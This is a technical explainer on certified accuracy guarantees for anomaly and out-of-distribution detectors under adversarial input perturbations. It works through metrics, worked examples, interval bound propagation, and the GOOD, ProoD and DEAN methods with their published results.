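# Certified accuracy guarantees for anomaly detectors under adversarial input perturbation

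## What a certified accuracy guarantee says

An anomaly detector picks out the few inputs that do not fit in with the rest, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones or an intruder's traffic on an office network. It usually learns from examples what normal inputs look like, then gives each new input a numerical anomaly score, which is higher for more anomalous inputs. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. An adversary who wants the detector to fail can often succeed by altering an input very slightly. A certified accuracy guarantee is a proved lower limit on how often the detector still decides correctly when an adversary may alter each input in any way within stated bounds.

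Card fraud is the everyday case. A bank's detector scores each payment on its amount, time and place, and the bank holds back the payments that score too high. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, study detectors for measurements that arrive over time and write the rule as

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1, & f(x)>\gamma\\ 0, & f(x)\le\gamma\end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the anomaly score of the input $x$, $\gamma$ is the threshold, and 1 stands for an alarm. A lower $\gamma$ catches more fraud and also stops more honest customers.

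Suppose that 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and that the detector raises 30 alarms, 15 of them for real fraud. Its recall, the share of anomalies that it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 50%. Its specificity, the share of normal inputs that it lets through, is 9,965 out of 9,980, or 99.85%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 99.8% even though it misses a quarter of the fraud, because anomalies are so rare. These four measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn anomaly scores higher than a randomly drawn normal input. An AUC of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups completely, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

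Much of the work on certificates concerns out-of-distribution detection, a task closely related to fraud detection in which an image classifier must detect pictures that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses the classifier's confidence for this, which is the probability it assigns to its top class. Low confidence marks a picture as out-of-distribution, so one minus the confidence can serve as the anomaly score.

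### Small changes chosen by an adversary

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make the detector err. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a chimpanzee and classifiers trained on ten classes that don't include chimpanzees. One of these classifiers was also trained to have low confidence on images outside its classes, and it has low confidence on the photograph. The researchers then searched for the change that would raise the classifier's confidence the most while altering each pixel value by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting change is hardly visible, but it makes the classifier overconfident.

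To prove anything about such changes, one first has to fix which of them the adversary may make. The usual way is to cap their size. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the numbers that make up an input, the two most common measures of size are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j| .$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation set of $x$ at size $r$, written $B_r(x)$, contains every version of $x$ within distance $r$. For an input of two numbers, this set is a disc under $\ell_2$ and a square under $\ell_\infty$, as Li, Xie and Li show in *SoK* (2020), a survey of certification methods.

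The two norms allow quite different attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, one of those in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), lets every pixel value in a picture change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels at once. An $\ell_2$ limit of 1.0 restricts the combined size of the changes, which the adversary can concentrate in one place or spread out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this limit allows a change of 255 levels to one pixel or 8 levels to each of 1,000 pixels. Neither norm suits every kind of data. In an example from Liu and colleagues, shifting a signal slightly in time preserves its meaning but increases its norm distance to another signal from 0.2 to 1.4. They therefore measure distance by dynamic time warping, which aligns the two signals in time before comparing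 them.

An adversary can attack the detector in two ways. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an anomaly so that its score falls to or below the threshold and it passes as normal. In a false-alarm attack, which Liu and colleagues call an "availability attack", the adversary alters a normal input so that its score rises above the threshold. A thief would use an evasion attack, while someone who wants to block honest customers or overwhelm the bank's staff with alarms would use a false-alarm attack.

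Some guarantees cover only evasion, where a perturbation makes an anomaly look normal. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) chose this narrower guarantee in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* for two reasons. First, an imperceptible change should never turn a truly anomalous image into a normal one, whereas a normal image overlaid with a strange pattern could arguably have become anomalous. Second, they wanted to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that robustness on normal inputs tends to bring. The first reason matters for every guarantee in the field, because they all assume that the true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. If a small change does turn a normal input into an anomaly, the guarantee counts the detector as correct for still calling it normal.

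### The guarantee, stated exactly

Take a test input $x$ with true label $y$, where 1 means anomaly and 0 means normal. The detector withstands every allowed attack on this input if

$$d(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in B_r(x).$$

A certificate is a proof that the decision is the same throughout $B_r(x)$, or a guarantee of this at a fixed confidence level. Certificates come from bounding the score over all of $B_r(x)$, bounding how fast the score can change, or computing statistics on noisy copies of the input. The certified radius $R(x)$ is the largest $r$ for which the certificate holds.

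Bitterwolf and colleagues give a certificate of this kind for their chimpanzee photograph. They prove that one of their networks assigns less than 22.7% confidence to every class for any picture within $\ell_\infty$ distance 0.01 of the photograph. Complete uncertainty among ten classes would give each class 10%. If pictures below, say, 30% confidence are treated as foreign, the decision on this photograph therefore holds under every allowed change, including changes that no one has thought of trying.

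Certified accuracy turns these single proofs into a figure for a test set of $m$ inputs:

$$\mathrm{CA}(r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and }\ R(x_i)\ge r\,\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An input therefore counts only if the decision is correct and is proven not to change within distance $r$. *MRCert* (2026), which deals with patches pasted onto images, defines the measure with the same two conditions, alongside clean accuracy, the share of correct decisions when nobody attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) specifies that a refusal to decide, which some certified detectors can make, counts as a failure, like a wrong answer.

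Other papers define certified accuracy more briefly, as the share of test inputs on which the method proves robustness. In the survey by Li and colleagues, this definition still requires correct predictions, because they define an attack as successful when the prediction differs from the true label. The perturbation set includes the unaltered input, so a detector that misclassifies that input is not robust on it, even if the adversary changes nothing.

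Certified accuracy is a function of $r$, and *AdaptDel* (2025) points out that a single number loses critical information about it. For example, the ranking of the image classifiers trained by Cohen and colleagues changes with the radius. They trained several versions with different amounts of noise and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One version has a certified accuracy of 37% at $\ell_2$ radius 1.0 and zero at radius 2.0. A version trained with more noise has 33% and 19% at the same radii, but its clean accuracy is 44%, compared with 57% for the first.

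### Four inputs and one threshold

In a simple example, the detector's input is a single number $x$, such as how far a sensor reading lies above or below its usual value. The anomaly score is $|x|$, the threshold is 3, and the adversary may change $x$ by up to 0.5. With one number per input, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are the same. The test set has two anomalies, at 3.3 and 4.0, and two normal inputs, at 2.7 and 1.0.

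| Input | True label | Decision without attack | Scores within the adversary's reach | Certified at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | anomaly | alarm (correct) | 2.8 to 3.8 | no |
| 4.0 | anomaly | alarm (correct) | 3.5 to 4.5 | yes |
| 2.7 | normal | no alarm (correct) | 2.2 to 3.2 | no |
| 1.0 | normal | no alarm (correct) | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes |

Clean accuracy is 100%. The adversary can lower the score of 3.3 to 2.8, causing a missed anomaly, and raise the score of 2.7 to 3.2, causing a false alarm. A change of 0.5 cannot move the scores of 4.0 or 1.0 across the threshold. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is therefore 50%. Certified recall (the same measure on anomalies alone) and certified specificity (on normal inputs alone) are also 50%.

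Whether an input passes depends on its distance from the threshold, which is 0.3 for the two inputs that fail, 1.0 for the anomaly at 4.0 and 2.0 for the normal input at 1.0. The same detector, with the same clean accuracy, therefore has a certified accuracy of 100% for changes smaller than 0.3, 50% for changes between 0.3 and 1.0, 25% between 1.0 and 2.0, and zero for anything larger.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

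Ideally, we would know the true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which the detector is correct for every member of the perturbation set, whether or not anyone can prove it. This is easy to compute in the example because the reachable scores form an interval. For a large neural network, computing it is usually infeasible, so researchers bound it from above and below.

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attacked accuracy}$$

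The left-hand inequality holds because a valid proof exists only where the decision is safe. It can be strict because a method may fail to find a proof for a safe input. Suppose an analyst of the four-point detector could prove only that the score changes at most twice as fast as the input, when in fact it changes at most as fast as the input. Under the analyst's bound, an input change of 0.5 could move the score by 1.0. The score of the anomaly at 4.0 could then fall to 3.0, which is not above the threshold, so the anomaly loses its certificate. Only the normal input at 1.0 keeps one. Certified accuracy drops to 25%, while the true worst-case accuracy stays at 50%.

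On the right-hand side, a successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Suppose an adversary only adds 0.5 to every input. The detector then raises a false alarm on 2.7 but still catches the anomaly at 3.3, which becomes 3.8. Attacked accuracy is 75%, which overstates the detector's robustness, because subtracting 0.5 from 3.3 would have hidden the anomaly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports both certified and attacked accuracy for its image classifiers, using a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack for the latter, and notes that attacked accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy.

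The four-point detector has a certified accuracy of 25% with the loose proof, a true worst-case accuracy of 50%, an attacked accuracy of 75% with the lazy attack, and a clean accuracy of 100%. Someone who saw only the certified and attacked accuracies, the two bounds that real studies offer, would know only that the true worst-case accuracy lies between 25% and 75%. Better proofs raise the lower bound and better attacks reduce the upper one, and if the two meet, the true value is known.

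A certified radius can be arbitrarily smaller than the radius within which the classifier's decision actually stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that makes the same decision for every input, yet their method certifies only a radius arbitrarily close to zero. An input without a certificate may therefore be robust or open to attack. Li and colleagues call a method complete if its failure to certify always means that a successful attack exists, and incomplete otherwise. Complete methods remove this uncertainty, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, which in practice has confined them to small networks.

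All three figures must be for the same detector, inputs and perturbation set. For example, a certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and an attacked accuracy at radius 0.5 do not give lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy at any single radius.

### Certified proportion is a different quantity

A certificate by itself proves that a decision does not change within the certified radius, not that it is correct. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm gives the same output on every input, so all its decisions qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius even though it detects no anomalies.

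The certified proportion is the share of inputs with a certificate, correct or not. Liu and colleagues report it as the share of test inputs with a certified radius above zero, and one line of their results comes very close to the detector that never gives an alarm. They turned three existing detectors into certified ones and ran them on a dataset of card transactions in which 0.17% of the entries are anomalies:

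| Certified detector | Certified proportion | Mean certified radius | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA | 99.86% | 0.232 | 0.003 | 0.300 |
| DeepSVDDTS | 91.55% | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.719 |
| TimesNet | 51.75% | 0.028 | 0.450 | 0.846 |

COUTA is the best of the three by a wide margin on certified proportion and mean radius, but it is useless as a fraud detector. Its AUC of 0.300 means that a random anomaly outscores a random normal transaction only 30% of the time, so reversing its ranking would improve it. TimesNet has certificates for barely half of the inputs, but it is the only one of the three with a non-negligible F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1). On this dataset, the order of the detectors by certified proportion is the exact reverse of their order by detection performance.

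That example comes from a single dataset, and elsewhere in the same study a high certified proportion goes along with good detection. But a high certified proportion does not by itself imply good detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy and certified proportion (there called "certified ratio") in separate columns, so a reader can see how many of the certificates belong to correct decisions.

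### What a full statement has to name

A complete guarantee for the four-point detector is that, with the score $|x|$ and the threshold 3, it decides correctly on two of the four inputs under every change of up to 0.5, whether the adversary aims at evasion or at false alarms. The proof is exact, so the guarantee needs no confidence level. The number of certified inputs can change with the score, the threshold, the inputs, the size of the allowed change, or the adversary's aim.

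The detector is the easiest part to get wrong, because some certification methods replace it. Randomized smoothing, the method behind the table above, runs the detector on many noisy copies of the input and uses the typical output. Liu and colleagues take the median score over 1,000 copies. The certificate then covers the smoothed detector, not the original. On the card transactions, smoothing lowered COUTA's AUC from 0.900 to 0.300, so the certificates don't cover the detector that separates fraud from ordinary payments.

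A detector can have a high certified AUC and still miss anomalies at the operator's threshold. Suppose the adversary in the four-point example can only evade detection, and so can alter only the anomalies. Their lowest reachable scores are 2.8 and 3.5, while the normal inputs stay at 2.7 and 1.0. Every anomaly still outscores every normal input, so the certified AUC, the proved lower limit on the AUC under attack, is 1.0. Certified recall at a threshold of 3 is only 50%, however, because the anomaly with the attacked score of 2.8 raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 would raise certified recall to 100%. A certified AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not whether the operator has chosen it.

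Certified accuracy also depends on the attack direction. Against evasion alone, three of the four inputs are safe and certified accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% when the attacker can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues therefore report certified results for the two directions in separate tables. In the evasion table, only anomalies with a certificate count as caught, and the false alarms are those that occur without an attack. In the false-alarm table, normal inputs without a certificate count as false alarms, and the anomalies caught are those the detector catches without an attack.

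A certificate in one norm may not cover an attacker whose changes are limited in another. If $d$ numbers can each change by $\varepsilon$, the total change can reach an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* considers an attacker who may move each of a set of traffic features by 0.05, which adds up to an $\ell_2$ length of roughly 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the dataset. The paper's certified $\ell_2$ radii are 0.05 and 0.15, and it states that they do not fully cover this attacker. A reader could easily mistake the certified radius of 0.05 for a match with the attacker's per-feature limit of 0.05.

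That leaves the test data and the confidence level, and both depend on how far the guarantee is supposed to reach.

### One input, a test set, and future inputs

A certificate for one input is the most reliable of the three. It holds for that input and its perturbation set, with no assumption about where the input came from. The guarantee is certain if the method is deterministic, but a method that relies on random noise has a small chance of issuing a false certificate, which Cohen and colleagues set at no more than 0.1% per input.

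A detector in use can also compute a certificate for a new payment without knowing whether it is fraudulent. The adversary may already have altered that payment. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius around the altered version, the original lies inside that radius, and the detector would have made the same decision about it. The certificate does not show whether that decision is correct. Certified accuracy is usually measured from clean test inputs, so it does not show how well certification works on altered ones. *MRCert* therefore adds a second measure, which counts the patched images that fool the unprotected classifier but for which the protected classifier recovers and certifies the correct label.

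Certified accuracy on a test set is a count of certificates, and with random noise the small error chances add up. Cohen and colleagues show how to correct for them. Let $Y$ of $m$ inputs be correct and certified according to the noisy procedure, let $\alpha$ be the error chance per input, and let $\rho$ be the chance of error that one accepts for the whole count. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the true share of inputs on which the smoothed classifier is correct and robust is at least

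$$\frac{q-\alpha-s}{1-\alpha},\qquad s=\frac{L}{3m}+\sqrt{2L\,\alpha(1-\alpha)/m}.$$

Here $q=Y/m$ is the share that the procedure reports, $L=\ln(1/\rho)$, and $s$ is an allowance for an unlucky run of false certificates.

Their best result on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, with $\alpha=0.001$. For 99% confidence in the whole count ($\rho=0.01$), the formula gives about 48.2%. They leave this correction out of their main results because it is small. But the 99% refers only to the random noise in the procedure. The formula treats the 500 images as fixed and doesn't account for how accuracy might differ on other images.

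A guarantee for future inputs requires the test inputs to be a random sample of what the detector will receive. It must also include an allowance for sampling error, which grows quickly when the sample contains few anomalies. The first condition may be roughly true for normal payments from one month to the next, but it is doubtful for anomalies, and Meinke and colleagues note that one does not know which unknown inputs to expect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks trained to give guarantees on one large collection of images also gave useful guarantees on other collections not used in training, such as handwritten letters shown to a classifier of digits. This is an encouraging experimental result about those collections, but it is not part of what the certificates prove.

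## Proofs that bound the anomaly score over every allowed input

A detector's decision can change only if the anomaly score crosses the threshold $\gamma$, so one way to certify a decision is to bound the score over the perturbation set $B_r(x)$. Let $\overline f(x)$ and $\underline f(x)$ be proved upper and lower bounds on the score over this set. If $\overline f(x)\le\gamma$, no false-alarm attack on the normal input $x$ can succeed. If $\underline f(x)>\gamma$, no evasion attack on the anomaly $x$ can succeed. Bounds close to the true extremes are hard to find without spending hours on each input.

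### Interval bound propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, adds constants (biases) and passes each result through a simple function $\sigma$. The usual choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value that each of these numbers can take. If the adversary may change every input number by up to $\epsilon$, the intervals start at $\underline x^{(0)}=x-\epsilon$ and $\overline x^{(0)}=x+\epsilon$. For layer $l$, with weights $W^{(l)}$ and biases $b^{(l)}$, Meinke and colleagues write the next limits as

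$$\overline x^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(l)}\overline x^{(l-1)}+W_-^{(l)}\underline x^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big),$$

$$\underline x^{(l)}=\sigma\big(W_+^{(l)}\underline x^{(l-1)}+W_-^{(l)}\overline x^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $W_+$ is $W$ with its negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ is $W$ with its positive entries set to zero. A weighted sum is largest when the numbers with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest, which gives the first formula. It is smallest in the opposite case, which gives the second. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives a valid new interval. After the last layer, the interval contains every output the adversary can reach. The whole calculation takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary run of the network.

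As an example, suppose two sensors ought to give the same reading, and a small network scores their disagreement as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The readings are 0.3 and 0.25, the adversary can change each by up to 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. IBP then gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| $x_2$ | 0.15 | 0.35 |
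| $x_1-x_2$ | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| $x_2-x_1$ | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0 | 0.40 |

The upper limit of 0.40 is above the threshold, so IBP does not certify the input. But the input is normal and robust, because the score is $|x_1-x_2|$ and the adversary can raise it to 0.25 at most, by moving the readings to 0.40 and 0.15. IBP gets 0.40 by adding the largest values of the two ReLU terms, which no single input can produce together, because one requires $x_1$ to be the larger reading and the other requires $x_2$ to be. Each term's interval is correct, but IBP ignores the relation between the terms.

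### Two ways to tighten the bound

A linear relaxation preserves some of that relation. Write $z=x_1-x_2$, which ranges from −0.15 to 0.25. Over this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line between its two end values, which is $0.625z+0.09375$. Likewise, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ never rises above $-0.375z+0.09375$. The score is therefore at most

$$0.25z+0.1875\le 0.25 .$$

This is the true maximum, and it certifies the input. The improvement comes from writing both limits in terms of the same $z$. Linear relaxations are rarely exact in larger networks, but *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified robustness, describes them as typically tighter than IBP, though less general.

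The other way is to split the problem into cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second ReLU term is zero and the first is at most 0.25. If $x_1<x_2$, the first is zero and the second is at most 0.15. The larger of the two bounds is again 0.25. A complete verifier does this systematically using branch and bound. It computes a quick bound, splits the problem where that bound is too loose, and bounds each part again. It doesn't need to split on a ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these ReLUs.

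There is also a way to avoid the extra work, which is to train the network so that its IBP bounds come out tight.

### GOOD: low confidence around every outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved such a bound in 2020 with GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), the method behind the chimpanzee certificate. An attacker evades their detector by raising its confidence on an outlier, so the certificate must set an upper limit on that confidence.

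A classifier for $K$ classes produces a number $f_k(x)$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the result. For each pair of classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute an upper limit $D_{kl}(x)$ on $f_k(x')-f_l(x')$ over all allowed inputs $x'$. The confidence then satisfies

$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{Conf}(x')\ \le\ \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-D_{kl}(x)}} .$$

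With ten classes, for example, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the confidence cannot exceed $1/(1+9e^{-0.97})$, or 22.7%. To obtain $D_{kl}$, the researchers subtract the last-layer weights of the two classes before applying the intervals. Bounding the two logits separately would ignore that both depend on the same numbers in the previous layer, which is the same mistake as in the sensor example.

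During training, the network sorts normal images into their classes as usual, while a second term in the loss penalizes a high confidence limit on outliers:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CUB}}(x;\epsilon)=\log\!\left(\frac{\big(\max_{k,l}D_{kl}(x)\big)^2}{2}+1\right).$$

The logarithm keeps the largest $D_{kl}$ from dominating the loss early in training, when it can be several orders of magnitude greater than the ordinary classification loss. Near zero, the expression behaves like half the square of the largest difference, so training continues to reduce small bounds. Even with the logarithm, IBP could make training unstable or cause it to fail, so the researchers gradually increased both $\epsilon$ and the weight of the second term.

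The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the internet. Some of these outliers show the same kinds of objects as the normal images. Forcing low confidence on them also lowers confidence on normal images, which makes the detector worse at separating the two groups. To address this, the researchers used a quantile variant. They ranked the outliers in each training batch by worst-case loss and applied the worst-case penalty only to the share $q$ with the lowest loss. For the rest, they set $\epsilon$ to zero, which penalizes confidence only on the unaltered image. GOOD<sub>80</sub> applies the worst-case penalty to 80% of the outliers and GOOD<sub>100</sub> to all of them.

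To compute the certified AUC, Bitterwolf and colleagues give each outlier the upper limit on its confidence and each normal image its actual confidence. They tested on outlier collections that they had not used in training. The normal images were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) or photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10):

| Normal images | Outliers | $\epsilon$ | Version | Clean AUC | Certified AUC |
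|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.3 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.3 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | letters (EMNIST) | 0.3 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| SVHN | classrooms (LSUN) | 0.03 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD<sub>80</sub> | 0.856 | 0.423 |
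| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.700 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | GOOD<sub>80</sub> | 0.940 | 0.380 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | GOOD<sub>100</sub> | 0.755 | 0.569 |

In the SVHN experiment, an adversary who can change every pixel value by 0.03 cannot push the AUC below 0.98 on either collection in the table. The network also classifies 96.3% of the house numbers correctly, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary network.

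CIFAR-10 is much harder, even though the adversary there has only a third of the range. CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes of photographs) looks a lot like CIFAR-10, and so do many of the training outliers. GOOD<sub>80</sub> detects unaltered outliers fairly well, but its certified AUC of 0.423 is below the 0.5 of random ranking. GOOD<sub>100</sub> has a certified AUC just above 0.5, but its clean AUC is worse than the 0.843 of a network trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD<sub>80</sub> the better compromise.

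The oddest result is for letters. GOOD<sub>100</sub> separates unaltered letters from digits almost perfectly without having seen a letter in training, yet its certified AUC is only 0.033. Its mean confidence is 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters. Outlier Exposure, a standard method that trains for low confidence on outliers without computing bounds, has a mean confidence of 87.9% on letters. The attacks in the same study reduced the AUC of GOOD<sub>100</sub> only to 0.538, so the true worst-case value could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538. Letters may be easy to disguise as digits when each pixel can change by 0.3, or the IBP bounds may be very loose for letters.

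These guarantees cover evasion but not false alarms, because the calculation uses the network's actual confidence on normal images. This restriction helps explain why GOOD loses so little classification accuracy. Training has to keep the network's output flat only around outliers, where there is nothing to classify, so the output can still change quickly around normal images, where the network must distinguish classes. GOOD<sub>80</sub> classifies 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for an IBP-trained classifier with certificates around the normal images, at a slightly smaller limit of 2/255.

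### ProoD: a small certified network beside an ordinary one

GOOD needs IBP bounds for the whole classifier, and these become loose in deep networks. Meinke and colleagues therefore divided the work between two networks in ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector), which they presented in 2021. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an image is normal (the $i$ stands for in-distribution). A separate classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities $p(y\mid x,i)$ on the assumption that the image is normal. ProoD combines them as

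$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big).$$

If the discriminator considers an image foreign, the result is close to $1/K$ for every class, whatever the classifier outputs. Assuming the worst about the classifier, namely that the adversary can drive its confidence to 1, gives the limit

$$\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{Conf}(x')\ \le\ \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}p(i\mid x')+\frac1K .$$

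Only the discriminator needs a bound. With ten classes, if interval bound propagation proves that the discriminator's output $p(i\mid x')$ stays below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28.

The discriminator has five layers and takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network. Its training loss uses the actual output for normal images and the IBP upper bound for outliers, so ProoD, like GOOD, covers only evasion. The researchers then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier in combination with it.

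The discriminator's loss gives normal images and outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were anomalies. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's output adjusts it to a different base rate. For example, $\Delta=3$ corresponds to about 20 normal images per outlier, since $e^3\approx 20$. A larger $\Delta$ lets normal images keep their high confidence, but it also weakens the certificates by raising the upper limits on confidence for outliers. Meinke and colleagues had no real base rate, so they chose $\Delta$ by its effect on the training outliers.

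They retrained the competing methods on a newer image collection for comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and $\epsilon=0.01$, the results were:

| Detector | Classification accuracy | CIFAR-100 outliers: clean / certified AUC | SVHN outliers: clean / certified AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 / 0 | 0.973 / 0 |
| GOOD<sub>80</sub>, retrained | 87.4% | 0.767 / 0.471 | 0.908 / 0.434 |
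| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.629 / 0.571 | 0.726 / 0.656 |
| ProoD, $\Delta=3$ | 95.0% | 0.898 / 0.461 | 0.983 / 0.533 |

Outlier Exposure has a certified AUC of zero because it provides no upper bound on the confidence. ProoD matches Outlier Exposure's accuracy, comes close to or exceeds its clean AUC, and has certificates about as good as GOOD's. The discriminator alone has the best certificates in the table but by far the worst clean detection. Combining it with the classifier weakens the certificates somewhat but greatly improves clean detection.

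When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its classification accuracy stayed below 25%. ProoD reached 77.2%, but its certified AUCs were weak, ranging from 0.09 to 0.23. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of nine types of animals, ProoD reached 97.3% accuracy and certified AUCs of 0.575 against flowers, 0.657 against cars and 0.674 against aircraft. The researchers believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for anomaly detection on high-resolution images.

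ProoD's guarantees extend beyond the radius used in training. At $\epsilon=8/255$, more than three times that radius, its certified AUC for CIFAR-100 outliers falls from 0.461 to 0.392. An operator who cannot retrain a classifier can attach a separately trained discriminator to it. On CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, this gave a certified AUC of 0.447, slightly lower than when the two were trained together.

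These figures look much worse once the operator has to choose a threshold. Meinke and colleagues set it so that 95% of normal images pass, so 5% cause false alarms. At that threshold, ProoD catches 52% of the unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 91% of the SVHN images, but its certified recall is 0.1% on CIFAR-100 and zero on SVHN. The retrained GOOD<sub>80</sub> has a certified recall of zero on both. Even on Restricted ImageNet, where ProoD's certified AUCs are higher, its certified recall is zero against flowers, cars and aircraft.

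The discriminator alone does better on this measure, with a certified recall of 12.5% for CIFAR-100 images, 15.1% for SVHN and 32% to 36% for the flowers, cars and aircraft. Anyone who wants guaranteed alarms at a fixed threshold has reason to prefer it to the full system, despite its poor clean AUC. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gave useful bounds at a fixed threshold.

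### Solving for the largest anomaly score

GOOD and ProoD build the proof into training. Böing, Klüttermann and Müller (2022), in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, start from a finished detector and use a solver to find how high its score can go near a normal input. They call this maximum the largest anomaly score:

$$\mathrm{LAS}(x)=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{Anom}(x').$$

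If both the score of $x$ and $\mathrm{LAS}(x)$ are below the threshold, no false-alarm attack within $\epsilon$ can succeed. Computing the exact maximum score within $\epsilon$ of $x$ would take far too long for one large network, so the detector is made of many small ones.

That detector, DEAN, is an ensemble of $m$ small ReLU networks, or submodels. Each submodel $f_i$ receives only a subset of the input's features, and its training pulls its output towards a fixed number $q_i$ on normal data. The submodels have no biases, so they cannot simply output the constant for every input. They have to pick up some regularity of the normal data, and an input that breaks the regularity produces an output away from $q_i$. The anomaly score combines these deviations:

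$$\mathrm{Anom}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(f_i(x)-q_i\big)^2}.$$

To verify the ensemble, the researchers first split it into submodels. For each submodel, they check whether any allowed input makes the deviation greater than a number $\delta$, using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. If such an input exists, the solver returns it, and they try a larger $\delta$. If not, they try a smaller one. Repeating this narrows down the submodel's worst-case error, $\mathrm{wce}_i$, to any chosen precision.

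They then merge the results into an upper limit for the whole ensemble:

$$\mathrm{LAS}(x)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{wce}_i^2}.$$

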